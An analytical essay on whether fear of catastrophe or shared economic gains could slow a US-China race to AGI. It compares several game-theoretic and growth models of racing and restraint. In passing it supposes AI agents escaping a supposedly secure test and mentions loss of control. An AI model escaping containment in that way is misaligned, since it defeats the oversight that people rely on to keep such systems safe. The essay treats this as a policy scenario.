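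In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of other AI companies called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. Amodei argued that this would require cooperation between the United States and China, but he also warned that China must not become the dominant AI power. Both governments reacted with suspicion. Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the race, ChinaTechNews reported, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Each side seems to have concluded that its own restraint would help the other.

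The Trump administration softened its tone after the September summit but still opposed regulation that would sharply reduce AI's economic value. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also told the APEC summit that AI was "almost completely good". Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition and that the United States had to stay ahead.

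China's objections are partly about how a limit would be enforced. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint tests of AI models could be used to collect intelligence on Chinese companies, and that Beijing would probably regard deep inspection of a model's code and training data as crossing a red line. Others doubt that an American promise would survive Congress or the next election. Beijing also has a diplomatic reason for caution, since a private arrangement with Washington would conflict with its claim to champion developing countries at the United Nations. Yet without inspection, a limit would depend on each side's word, which Chinese observers themselves consider difficult to verify.

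## Would fear of a shared disaster slow two rational rivals?

In 2026 the United States and China talked about the dangers of AI but did not agree to limit its development. Perhaps their leaders did not fear a disaster enough, or perhaps fear of a disaster that would hit both countries gives neither a reason to stop. Two recent models of the race differ on the second possibility. In one, a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable, while in the other the size of the danger has no effect on the decision to go ahead.

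Both models are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In both, each country is a single decision-maker that correctly calculates its expected gains and losses. Real governments do not behave like this, but the models are still useful for checking whether fear would be enough to slow them even if they did.

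### When the danger outweighs the advantage

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that simultaneously choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*, which is normally smaller. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

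Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. These numbers are invented. The table gives the expected payoffs for the United States, and China's are the mirror image.

| Choices | Formula | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 60 |
| Only the US accelerates | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 66 | 46 |
| Only China accelerates | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 34 | 14 |
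| Both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, the United States does better by accelerating, whether China holds back (66 against 60) or accelerates (50 against 34), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 30, the United States prefers to hold back if China does (60 against 46), and it becomes an assurance game.

The change happens when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). In this example that threshold is 16, although the gap between coming first and coming second is 80. Abraham and colleagues describe the threshold as the point where the risk outweighs the first-mover advantage, but the danger has to outweigh only part of that advantage, because accelerating improves a country's odds without guaranteeing that it wins.

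An incident that raised both governments' estimate of *c* from 10 to 30 could therefore make an agreement possible but not certain. If American leaders are sure that China will accelerate, they expect 60 − *c* from accelerating and 44 − *c* from slowing down, so they accelerate however large *c* is.

In practice, American leaders would be unsure whether China would hold back. Let *q* be the probability they give to China holding back. Holding back is better for the United States when *q* times *c* is more than 16. With a danger of 30, American leaders need to be more than 53% confident that China will hold back, and with a danger of 80 they need to be more than 20% confident. Greater fear lowers the confidence they need, but if they are certain that China won't hold back, restraint is the worse choice however great the danger.

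Abraham and colleagues also model a longer contest in which AGI might arrive in any round, and both countries earn ordinary returns from their AI in the meantime. When *c* is 10, it is 6 too low to make restraint stable on its own. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is still stable as long as holding back earns about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, holding back has to earn 6 more per round. A capability shock could therefore make restraint harder by convincing both governments that AGI is close, which would lead them to give less weight to ordinary returns.

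In the longer contest, each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. This threat works only if each can detect the other's acceleration. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude that restraint needs verification and a shared understanding of the danger. They cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which a common danger led rivals to restrain themselves. The convention is an awkward example because the Soviet Union ran a secret germ-weapons programme in violation of it.

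### Why the danger can cancel out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper he revised in May 2026, starts with a race that is already under way. Each side can deploy AGI first and become the leader, or wait and become the follower. The result depends on five quantities:

- *V* is the value of the system if it is safe.
- *I* is the investment that the leader makes.
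- *S* is the follower's share of the value.
- *p* is the chance that the system is safe.
- *D* is the cost of the disaster to each side if it is not.

The leader expects a payoff of (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*. The follower avoids the investment, *I*, but would suffer the same disaster, because Tan assumes that a failed AGI would ruin everyone.

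A side deploys first if leading is worth more than following. The term (1 − *p*)*D* is the same in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison, and what remains is (1 − *S*)*pV* − *I* > *SpV*. As long as the follower's share is below one half, this means that each side wants to deploy once *V* exceeds

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*).

This is the race threshold. It does not contain *D*, which Tan calls the cancellation effect.

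The break-even threshold is the value at which the leader expects neither a gain nor a loss. Here the comparison is with zero, so the disaster stays in:

(*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*p*).

Suppose *I* is 10, *S* is 0 and *p* is 0.8. The race threshold is then 10/0.8, or 12.5. The break-even threshold is 37.5 if *D* is 100 and 87.5 if *D* is 300. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because each side deploys there even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tripling the harm from the disaster widens this region from 25 points to 75 but does not delay deployment.

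A system worth 30 falls inside the region. When *D* is 100, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20. When *D* is 300, they expect to lose 46 and 60. Leading is better by 14 in both cases. Someone responsible for both countries would count the damage to both and, with *D* at 100, would wait until the system was worth 62.5.

Nuclear deterrence works differently, as Tan points out. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the cost of nuclear retaliation counts only against striking, and a larger *D* makes a first strike less attractive. In his AGI race, a country that waits still faces the risk of disaster because the other side deploys anyway.

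A penalty that falls only on the leader would not cancel out. Tan suggests making developers post collateral that they lose if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In the example, a penalty of 50 for an unsafe system would raise the race threshold from 12.5 to 25. The penalty would have to be twice *D*, the harm from a global disaster, to match the choice of someone responsible for both countries, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much collateral. Even a much smaller penalty would need an authority to collect it, and none stands above the United States and China. Sharing the prize, which raises *S*, also raises the race threshold.

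### Believing that your own side is safer

So far both sides have had the same chance of building a safe system. Tan also considers a side that thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. If it waits, it expects to face a greater risk of disaster from the rival's system, so *D* no longer cancels. With *S* at 0, and *r* as its estimate of the rival's safety, its race threshold becomes

(*I* − *D*(*p* − *r*)) / *p*.

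If a side rates its own safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75, and *D* is 100, this difference of five percentage points halves its threshold from 12.5 to 6.25. If *D* is 200, the threshold falls to zero, and the side would deploy a worthless system just to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan calls this extra motive, *D*(*p* − *r*), the "saviour premium".

A side that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's therefore speeds up when it fears disaster. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who all head American AI companies. Both sides can believe they are the safer one, although at least one must be wrong.

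The premium is negative for a side that thinks it is less safe than its rival. If it rates itself at 0.75 and its rival at 0.8, with *D* at 100, its threshold rises to 20. A government would rarely admit to being less safe, but it might privately believe it after a bad accident at home.

### Would a warning shot make no difference?

Tan concludes that a warning shot would not slow the race by itself. It might convince both sides that *D* is larger, but *D* cancels out. If one side thinks it is safer than the other, the warning shot would make that side race faster. He makes an exception for an incident severe enough to lead to penalties or prize-sharing.

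This conclusion is too strong, even within his model. An incident can also change *p*, the chance that a system is safe, which does not cancel out. Suppose that AI agents escape from a supposedly secure test, and both governments lower their estimate of *p* from 0.8 to 0.5. The race threshold then rises from 12.5 to 20, so neither side would deploy a system worth 15, which both would have deployed before the incident.

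The incident might only delay deployment. If the value of the system doubles every year, it takes about eight months to grow from 12.5 to 20. If it was already worth 100, the incident causes no delay. The break-even threshold also rises, from 37.5 to 120 when *D* is 100, so the suicide region is wider as well as higher, and the governments would be taking a worse gamble when they deployed.

Waiting does have some value, however, because Tan assumes that research improves safety, quickly at first and then more slowly. If one year of research gives a 50% chance of a safe system, two years give 75% and three years give 87.5%. With *V* at 30 and *D* at 100, the leader expects to lose 12.5 by deploying after two years and to gain 3.75 by deploying after three. Each side would prefer to wait the extra year if it were sure the other would too.

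Tan's game does not allow for that, because each side compares only leading with following, and in every outcome at least one side deploys. He explains that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, while his model treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. Treating it that way is reasonable for the last weeks of a race, but it assumes much of what he sets out to show.

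His formula can also include the chance, again *q*, that the rival holds back. If neither side gains or loses anything when both hold back, and *S* is 0, the race threshold becomes (*I* + *q*(1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*.

| Chance that the rival also holds back | Race threshold, *D* = 100 | Race threshold, *D* = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 100% | 37.5 | 87.5 |

Tan's result appears only in the top row, where the rival is certain to accelerate. Once there is some chance that the rival will hold back, a larger disaster raises the threshold, as in a nuclear standoff. In the RAND model, *c* also cancels when the rival is certain to accelerate. The danger therefore works the same way in both models, which differ mainly in their assumptions about the rival's behaviour.

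The cancellation also depends on the disaster being equally bad for both sides, whoever causes it. That may be true of human extinction, but it is less true of a failed power grid or a financial crash, which would probably do the most damage in the country that deployed the system. If the side that waited suffered only half the damage, the thresholds would be the same as in the 50% row. A government acting on Tan's logic would therefore be more cautious about an accident that ruined its own economy than about one that ended civilisation. It could act on that caution without a treaty, by regulating at home.

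### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to acquire AGI would defeat its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept the beliefs of the race's supporters that superintelligent AI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

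If this is true, each country has a strong reason to attack the other's project before it is finished. Data centres and chip factories would be the obvious targets. Good security might stop the rival from stealing the technology and keeping up, but would give it even more reason to attack. A system that could defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. An American project meant to protect the country's democracy might also end it, because even a system that obeyed its makers could let a few people overpower their own country's institutions.

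They conclude that both countries would prefer that neither built such a system, which makes the race an assurance game. They also show why a government might still build one. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Washington considers loss of control and Chinese military dominance equally bad, it will build, because building carries the lower risk.

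An incident could reverse this decision by raising the risk of losing control to 25%, and inspections could do the same by lowering the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5%. The danger affects Washington's choice here because Washington thinks China will probably hold back.

Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because each side needs less trust in the other to hold back when the race is more dangerous. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a government that is more than about 11% sure its rival will do the same.

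That figure depends a lot on how bad it is to be left behind. If holding back alone is worth −50, a natural value for being at a rival's mercy, the government has to be 86% sure that its rival will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a mutual race would be almost as bad, and if it is worth −40, the figure falls to 56%. Their argument shows that restraint can be rational for governments that care only about their own survival, but it doesn't show that weak verification would be enough.

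They are also optimistic about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres and to be separate from the civilian economy, so inspectors could look for it without learning much else. They admit that training spread across many sites would make this harder. This separation is already hard to see in the United States, where the companies that develop the most capable models also sell AI to the public.

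Verification might even make a race more dangerous in its late stages. Tan argues that the leader has time to be careful as long as inspectors can confirm that its rival is far from AGI. But once they report that one side is close, the other may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, adds the option of sabotage. In Root's simplest game, cooperation gives the United States and China the highest economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeated play, the prospect of new "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make the competition worse. Cooperation can become possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time, including misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

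Repeated play can help cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but it makes matters worse in Root's. Whether a long rivalry favours restraint therefore depends on what each side can do to the other between rounds. Root's study supports the idea that shared danger could lead to cooperation, but it is not independent confirmation, because similar assumptions tend to produce similar results and neither study tests the idea on the behaviour of real governments.

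### How bad would it be to come second?

The motive to race also depends on what happens to the loser. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed country could survive coming second (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, 2025).

To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. The rival could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or move its weapons at random. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because the rival could still smuggle a bomb into a city or send one by underwater drone. Fearon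 doubts that even a superintelligent system could give a leader much confidence that such an attack would succeed.

He gives the example of North Korea, which has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, an AI-driven economic boom would not allow either the United States or China to conquer the other.

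If leaders accepted this, the gap between *A* and *B* in the RAND model would shrink. If it fell from 80 to 30 in the earlier example, a danger of just over 6 would make restraint stable. The original danger of 10 would therefore be enough without any incident.

The argument affects Tan's model in a similar way. His formula gives the follower nothing when *S* is 0, but he describes the follower as losing its sovereignty, which is surely worse than getting nothing. If the follower's payoff from following a safe leader were −5 instead of 0, the race threshold would fall from 12.5 to 7.5, and at −12.5 it would fall to zero. Fearon's argument is a reason to think this loss is small, at least for a country with secure nuclear forces.

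But a country that is safe from invasion could still lose markets, allies or disputed territory. Fearon says that better targeting could help China in an attack on Taiwan. He also expects countries to respond to any threat to their nuclear forces with costly and possibly dangerous countermeasures. He argues against panic over a rival's lead, but he says he has no considered view on AI systems that act against human interests, so his chapter is not a reason to think that the technology is safe.

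Leaders would also have to believe this argument. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. After Sputnik, American leaders built missiles to close a gap that did not exist. A leader who wrongly thinks that coming second would be fatal has the same motive to race or attack as one who is right.

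Fearon is more hopeful that the United States and China could cooperate to keep AI-designed biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists and other small groups. This would be difficult because the same research has great medical and commercial value. But neither country would have to give up its place in the race. That may be why threats from non-state groups helped bring AI safety back onto the agenda in April 2026, though fear of AGI had not.

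### Which belief must an incident change?

A government could learn several things from an incident. The table applies each one to Tan's example, with *I* at 10, *S* at 0, *D* at 100, safety at 0.8 on both sides and a rival that is certain to deploy. The race threshold is 12.5 before the incident, and a higher threshold means the government waits longer.

| What the government concludes | Change in the example | New race threshold |
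|---|---|---|
| A disaster would be worse than it thought | *D* rises to 300 | 12.5 |
| Nobody's systems are as safe as it thought | Safety falls to 0.5 on both sides | 20 |
| Its own systems are less safe | Own safety falls to 0.6 | 50 |
| Its rival's systems are less safe | Rival's safety falls to 0.7 | 0 |
| Coming second would be worse | Following a safe leader costs 5 | 7.5 |
| The rival might hold back | A 50% chance that it does | 25 |
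| The rival might hold back, and a disaster would be worse | A 50% chance, and *D* rises to 300 | 50 |

The directions are informative, though the exact values mean little. The same accident could slow down a government that blamed its own engineers and speed up one that blamed its rival's engineers. For example, the 2026 break-ins all involved American models. An American official could take them as a reason to wait, while a Chinese official could take them as a reason not to let the United States build more powerful AI first.

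A government that comes to doubt its own AI systems may slow down even if its rival does not. For fear to slow both countries, an incident has to change what each expects the other to do. Washington and Beijing must each learn that the other is frightened enough to hold back, and each must know that the other has learned this. If both governments were alarmed but kept it private, each would still expect its rival to go ahead.

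The most convincing evidence would be a sacrifice that the other side can see. The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1958 was one, since instruments could detect many of the tests that would break it. An AI company or a government could stop a large training run after an accident, but its rival would need some way to know that the run had stopped. A Chinese official who believed Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" would have put the chance of American restraint close to zero. At that level, the size of the disaster does not affect the choice in either model.

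## Could economic gains weaken the motive to race?

A government that is sure its rival will go ahead has little reason to wait, even if it fears a disaster. Economic gains might give it a better reason. Losing the race becomes bearable if the loser receives part of the profits. Both countries might also grow so rich that further gains are no longer worth risking their survival. They might trade so much that neither wants a conflict, or find that they earn more by using AI than by being the first to invent the next system. Each argument depends on a different assumption about AI, and each works only if the leaders who decide whether to race care about the gains.

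### Paying the side that comes second

In Tan's race model, each side deploys its system once the value exceeds the race threshold, which rises with the follower's share of the gains. The table uses the earlier example, with an investment of 10, an 80% chance that the system is safe, and a loss of 100 for each side in a disaster.

| Follower's share | Race threshold | Leader's break-even threshold |
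|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 50 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 50% | None, since neither side wants to lead | 75 |

A 25% share doubles the race threshold, so both sides wait longer. But it also makes leading less profitable, so the range in which they deploy at an expected loss is as wide as before. At 40%, the threshold is 62.5 and that range disappears. Someone responsible for both countries would deploy at the same threshold.

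Tan gives a formula for the share that achieves this, where *p* is the chance of a safe system, *D* the cost of the disaster to each side and *I* the investment:

*S*\* = (1 − *p*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*).

If the disaster would cost 300 instead of 100, the required share rises from 40% to about 46%, and it stays below half however high that cost goes. With an equal split, the follower would do better than the leader because it would get the same income without paying for the investment, so each side might wait for the other to build the system. Tan still thinks it is sensible to err towards too much sharing, since a delay would do much less harm than a catastrophe and nobody knows the values of *p* and *D*.

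Sharing has a similar effect in the RAND model of the choice before a race begins. If the winner gave the loser 25 of its 100, a danger of 10 would be enough to make restraint stable, although it is too small without sharing.

Tan also recommends sharing as a complement to inspections, because a guaranteed share would give a country less reason to rush when it learns that its rival is close to AGI.

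### Who would make the winner pay?

Tan envisions a treaty version of the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues designed for companies. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) describes it as a promise to donate a significant part of any future profits so large that a firm could not earn them without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. Making this promise costs a firm little today, because it will probably never have to pay.

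*Democratising AI* (2023) lists the clause among several ways to spread AI profits, partly to keep the gap between leading and lagging nations from growing. But an American firm's donation to humanity would not benefit the Chinese government in particular. The money would have to go to the rival country to change the race, and few American voters would want OpenAI to pay the Chinese government.

Most proposals for international benefit-sharing are aimed at countries other than the United States and China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes shared AI resources and technology as an incentive for states that are not at the forefront of AI. It cites a report by Claire Dennis and colleagues, who suggest that leading states might also like the idea because it could increase their share of the world market. That motive is compatible with a race,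 since the United States and China could each share AI with poorer countries to win customers from the other.

The review also describes a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international body that would certify countries' compliance with safety standards. To be certified, a country would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The United States and China together could use these restrictions to put great pressure on a small country. They would find it much harder to discipline each other, because each has a large home market and could retaliate.

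Taxes have a related weakness. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, points out that a few rich countries host most of the advanced chips and leading firms, so those countries decide the tax rates. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) warns that countries may compete for those firms by asking little of them, which leaves less for the public. It cites Norway's oil fund as proof that a state can save a windfall for its citizens, but Norway does not share the fund with rival oil producers.

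The effect of a promise depends on how much each side trusts it. Suppose the two governments promise each other a 40% share, but both think there is only a 50% chance that the winner will pay. The expected share is then 20%, and the race threshold falls from 62.5 to about 21. If a government also plans to break its own promise, its threshold falls to about 16, not much above the 12.5 it would have with no agreement.

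The main difficulty with prize-sharing is enforcement. If AGI gives the winner control over every other country's army and economy, as Tan assumes, nobody can make the winner share. If Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed loser would remain secure, the loser could punish a winner who broke the agreement, but coming second would also be less terrible, so sharing would be less needed.

The two governments could reduce the problem by exchanging valuable assets before either knows who will win. They might swap shares in their leading AI companies, or each host some of the data centres that run the other's best models. The winner could still seize the other country's assets, but it would lose its own assets there. Both ideas are far from current policy, since the United States restricts even the sale of its best AI chips to China.

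The losing country's leaders would notice a payment to their treasury, but they might care less about gains that came as cheaper medicines and better software. Its citizens could benefit enormously while their government still regarded the race as lost.

### Having more to lose

An extra $1,000 a year matters much more to someone who lives on $5,000 than to someone who lives on $500,000. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. It implies that a society should become more careful as it grows richer, because extra income adds less to people's lives and people value their lives more.

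The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, turned this idea into a rule for using a dangerous AI. Let *g* be the annual growth that the AI makes possible, and *δ* the annual chance that it kills everyone. Let *v* be the value that people put on a year of life, divided by what an average person consumes in a year. Society should keep using the AI until

*v* = *g* / *δ*.

For the United States, Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, which makes *v* roughly 6. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right side is 10, so Americans should use it until rising incomes bring *v* to 10. If the risk is 2%, the right side is 5, which is already below *v*, so they should stop immediately.

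How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, *v* is 6 + ln *c* when *γ* is 1, and reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 times today's level. When *γ* is 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1, and reaches 10 at about 1.6 times today's level.

| *γ* | Consumption at which to stop | Years of AI use | Total chance of extinction |
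|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

When *γ* is above 1, there is a ceiling on how much anyone can benefit from consumption. In a second model, Jones has society take the whole risk at once. With *γ* at 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% annual growth, and only up to 7.1% for infinite consumption. If leaders thought like this, a much larger economic gain would barely increase the risk they were willing to take.

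Medicine is an important exception. If the AI also halved the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk in the growth case would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does, because it directly offsets the risk of death. Leaders would also benefit personally, and both presidents are over seventy.

Jones describes his annual risks as "completely made up", so the precise results matter less than the pattern. The pattern also implies that the United States and China should tolerate different levels of risk. With *γ* at 2, *v* is 6 at today's American level of consumption but 2.5 at half that level. In return for 10% growth, the richer society should accept an annual risk of up to about 1.7%, and the poorer one up to 4%. China's consumption per person is well below America's, so by this reasoning its citizens should accept more risk for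 the same growth. Growth in China would make the two countries' attitudes to risk more alike.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study what happens when a society can spend money on safety. They write the annual risk as

*δ* = *δ̄A*<sup>*α*</sup>*x*<sup>*β*</sup>,

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the part of potential output that people consume, and *δ̄* is a constant. Better technology raises the risk, and a society lowers it by consuming less than it could. Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the whole gain, the risk doubles. If they keep consumption where it was and spend the gain on safety, the risk halves.

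At first, the best policy is to spend nothing on safety, because people are poor and the danger is small. Later they value safety enough to give up a growing share of their potential consumption for it, and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if *γ* is above 1, because otherwise the risk never falls fast enough.

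In the main simulation, *γ* is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and today's risk is about 0.1% a year. The risk rises for roughly another 25 years and then falls, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. In the very long run, consumption grows by 0.8% a year and the risk falls by 0.4% a year, so the risk takes about 170 years to halve. If technology grew by 10% a year, halving would take about 35 years, which is still long compared with the American lead over China of about a year or less.

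These results are also an odd basis for restraint, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster growth usually makes survival more likely. It shortens the dangerous period and brings forward the wealth that pays for safety. In their simulation, a ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In their revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. But they are considering what happens when all technology accelerates together. They accept that the effect is unclear when the danger comes from developing new systems rather than living with existing ones, and much of the danger in an AI race comes from development.

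Some evidence suggests that people become more careful as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that health has taken a rising share of spending, and interprets the growth of research on alternative energy as a similar move towards safety. However, a country can spend more on health without giving up a lead over a military rival, and governments also fund alternative energy to reduce oil imports.

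### Would two rich rivals hold back?

The models by Jones and by Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a single planner who chooses for everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) restates the finding that rising wealth should eventually bring the risk down, but adds that a lack of coordination could prevent this. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, one participant objected that fear of being conquered can drive dangerous spending however much people consume. The Cold War supports this objection, since Americans and Soviet citizens were much richer in 1980 than in 1950, and their governments had far more nuclear weapons.

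*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), an unfinished student draft, puts Jones's model into a race between two teams. The loser receives a fixed fraction of what the winner consumes. The leader would like to stop where Jones's planner would, but keeps going if stopping would let its rival overtake it. Both sides get richer as the race continues, and eventually the rival has so much that winning is not worth the extra danger. In this model, wealth ends the race, though usually later than it should.

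How much later depends on what the loser gets. The table uses Currie's values of 10% growth, a 1% annual risk and a *γ* of 1. The leader's head start is equivalent to 1.8 years of AI use, about half of what the leader would need to stop at the best point if the loser received 70%.

| Loser's consumption, as a share of the winner's | Years of AI use | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 140 | 25% |
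| 80% | 65 | 52% |
| 84% or more | 40 | 67% |

If the loser gets 84% or more, the race does no additional harm, because the rival accepts second place when the leader stops at the planner's 40 years. The example is extreme, since a *γ* of 1 makes people unusually willing to gamble. But it suggests that growing wealth and prize-sharing weaken the motive to race more together than either does alone. If the loser gets little, even very rich rivals may keep racing for a long time.

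Economic gains can weaken the motive to race only if they arrive while the race is still going on. If AI enriches the United States and China steadily for twenty years before anyone builds a system that decides the race, their leaders will have more to protect when they choose whether to keep racing. If most of the wealth comes after that system is built, they will have to make that choice at roughly today's incomes.

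Money may not be what stops a government from being careful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading laboratory that first spends all its computing power on safety research, then repeats its normal path of development. The model relies on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of losing control of AI if development proceeds at full speed. Even if safety research is as unproductive as the plan can tolerate, the plan cuts this risk to 8% and gives up 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

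Any of Jones's more cautious societies would accept that bargain. A company might not, because its customers would get nothing for the first two years. A government could compensate the company, but it could not as easily remove the scenario's other limit, which allows only a year of delay. That limit is based on an estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

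It is also unclear whose wealth would affect the decision to race. Jones measures the value of life to an average citizen, but national leaders make the decision. A president who expects to lose office, or to see the country dominated by its rival, may give little weight to voters' new prosperity. Voters who have grown richer might demand more safety, and an American president would have to listen to them to some extent. Chinese leaders also worry about public opinion, but they do not face an election over it.

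### Does trade keep rivals peaceful?

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British writer Norman Angell argued that trade and finance had made conquest unprofitable for industrial countries. Those countries went to war with each other four years later. The war does not refute Angell, who claimed only that war would be unprofitable, but it shows that leaders may fight even when their countries lose by it.

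Later researchers tested the idea statistically, across many pairs of states. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), Oneal and Russett found that from 1950 to 1985, states that traded heavily with each other, relative to the size of their economies, had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri had found the opposite for 1870 to 1938, using a different measure of dependence. In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Martin, Mayer and Thoenig offered a partial explanation. They found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with the rest of the world makes it more likely, because each country then depends less on the other.

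On balance, this evidence favours the view that direct trade discourages war, but the effect is hard to isolate. Companies avoid countries they expect their own country to fight, so peace also causes trade. The studies also cover wars and military disputes, so they provide little evidence about technology races. The United States and China have traded heavily for decades and are still racing. Trade might therefore do more to deter either country from attacking the other's data centres than to slow AI development.

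The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders act on the trade they expect rather than the trade they have now. A country that depends on imports and expects them to continue has a strong reason to keep the peace. If it expects to be cut off, the same dependence becomes a reason to fight while it still can. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington stopped the supply in the summer of 1941, and it attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

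A government has less to lose by causing a break in trade with a rival if it already expects one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trade is worth 10 a year and the government discounts the future at 5% a year. If it expects the trade to last forever, keeping the relationship is worth 10/0.05, or 200. If it sees a 20% chance each year that the trade will end for good, the value falls to 10/(0.05 + 0.20), or 40, even though trade today is the same in both cases.

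By this standard, the trade truce gave both governments only a weak reason for restraint, since they extended it by just two months and Washington soon tightened its chip controls. A Chinese planner who sees this will expect less American technology next year, however much arrives this year, and will invest in domestic chips. Similarly, an American planner who remembers China's restrictions on rare earths will look for other suppliers. If Copeland is right, a credible promise to sell a modest number of chips for ten years would calm the rivalry more than one very large sale. Such a promise would also help China build better AI, which is why Washington restricts chip sales.

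AI would strengthen the commercial argument if it made the two countries need each other more, for example because each controlled materials or components that the other could not replace. It could also weaken the argument, because a country whose robots and software can make most things cheaply at home has less need for foreign suppliers.

In Copeland's account, expected trade influences leaders because they value it as a source of long-term national power. But a leader who wants trade for that reason will give it up if AI offers a quicker way to gain power. Companies support trade more dependably, and American chip makers have lobbied for sales to China, but neither government has let its companies set the policy. The clearest benefit of trade so far is that negotiations over it in 2026 gave the two governments a forum for discussing AI.

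### Using AI instead of inventing it first

Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, argues that a country gains more from spreading an important technology through its economy than from inventing it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he examines three industrial revolutions and focuses on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which are useful in almost every industry and take decades to raise productivity.

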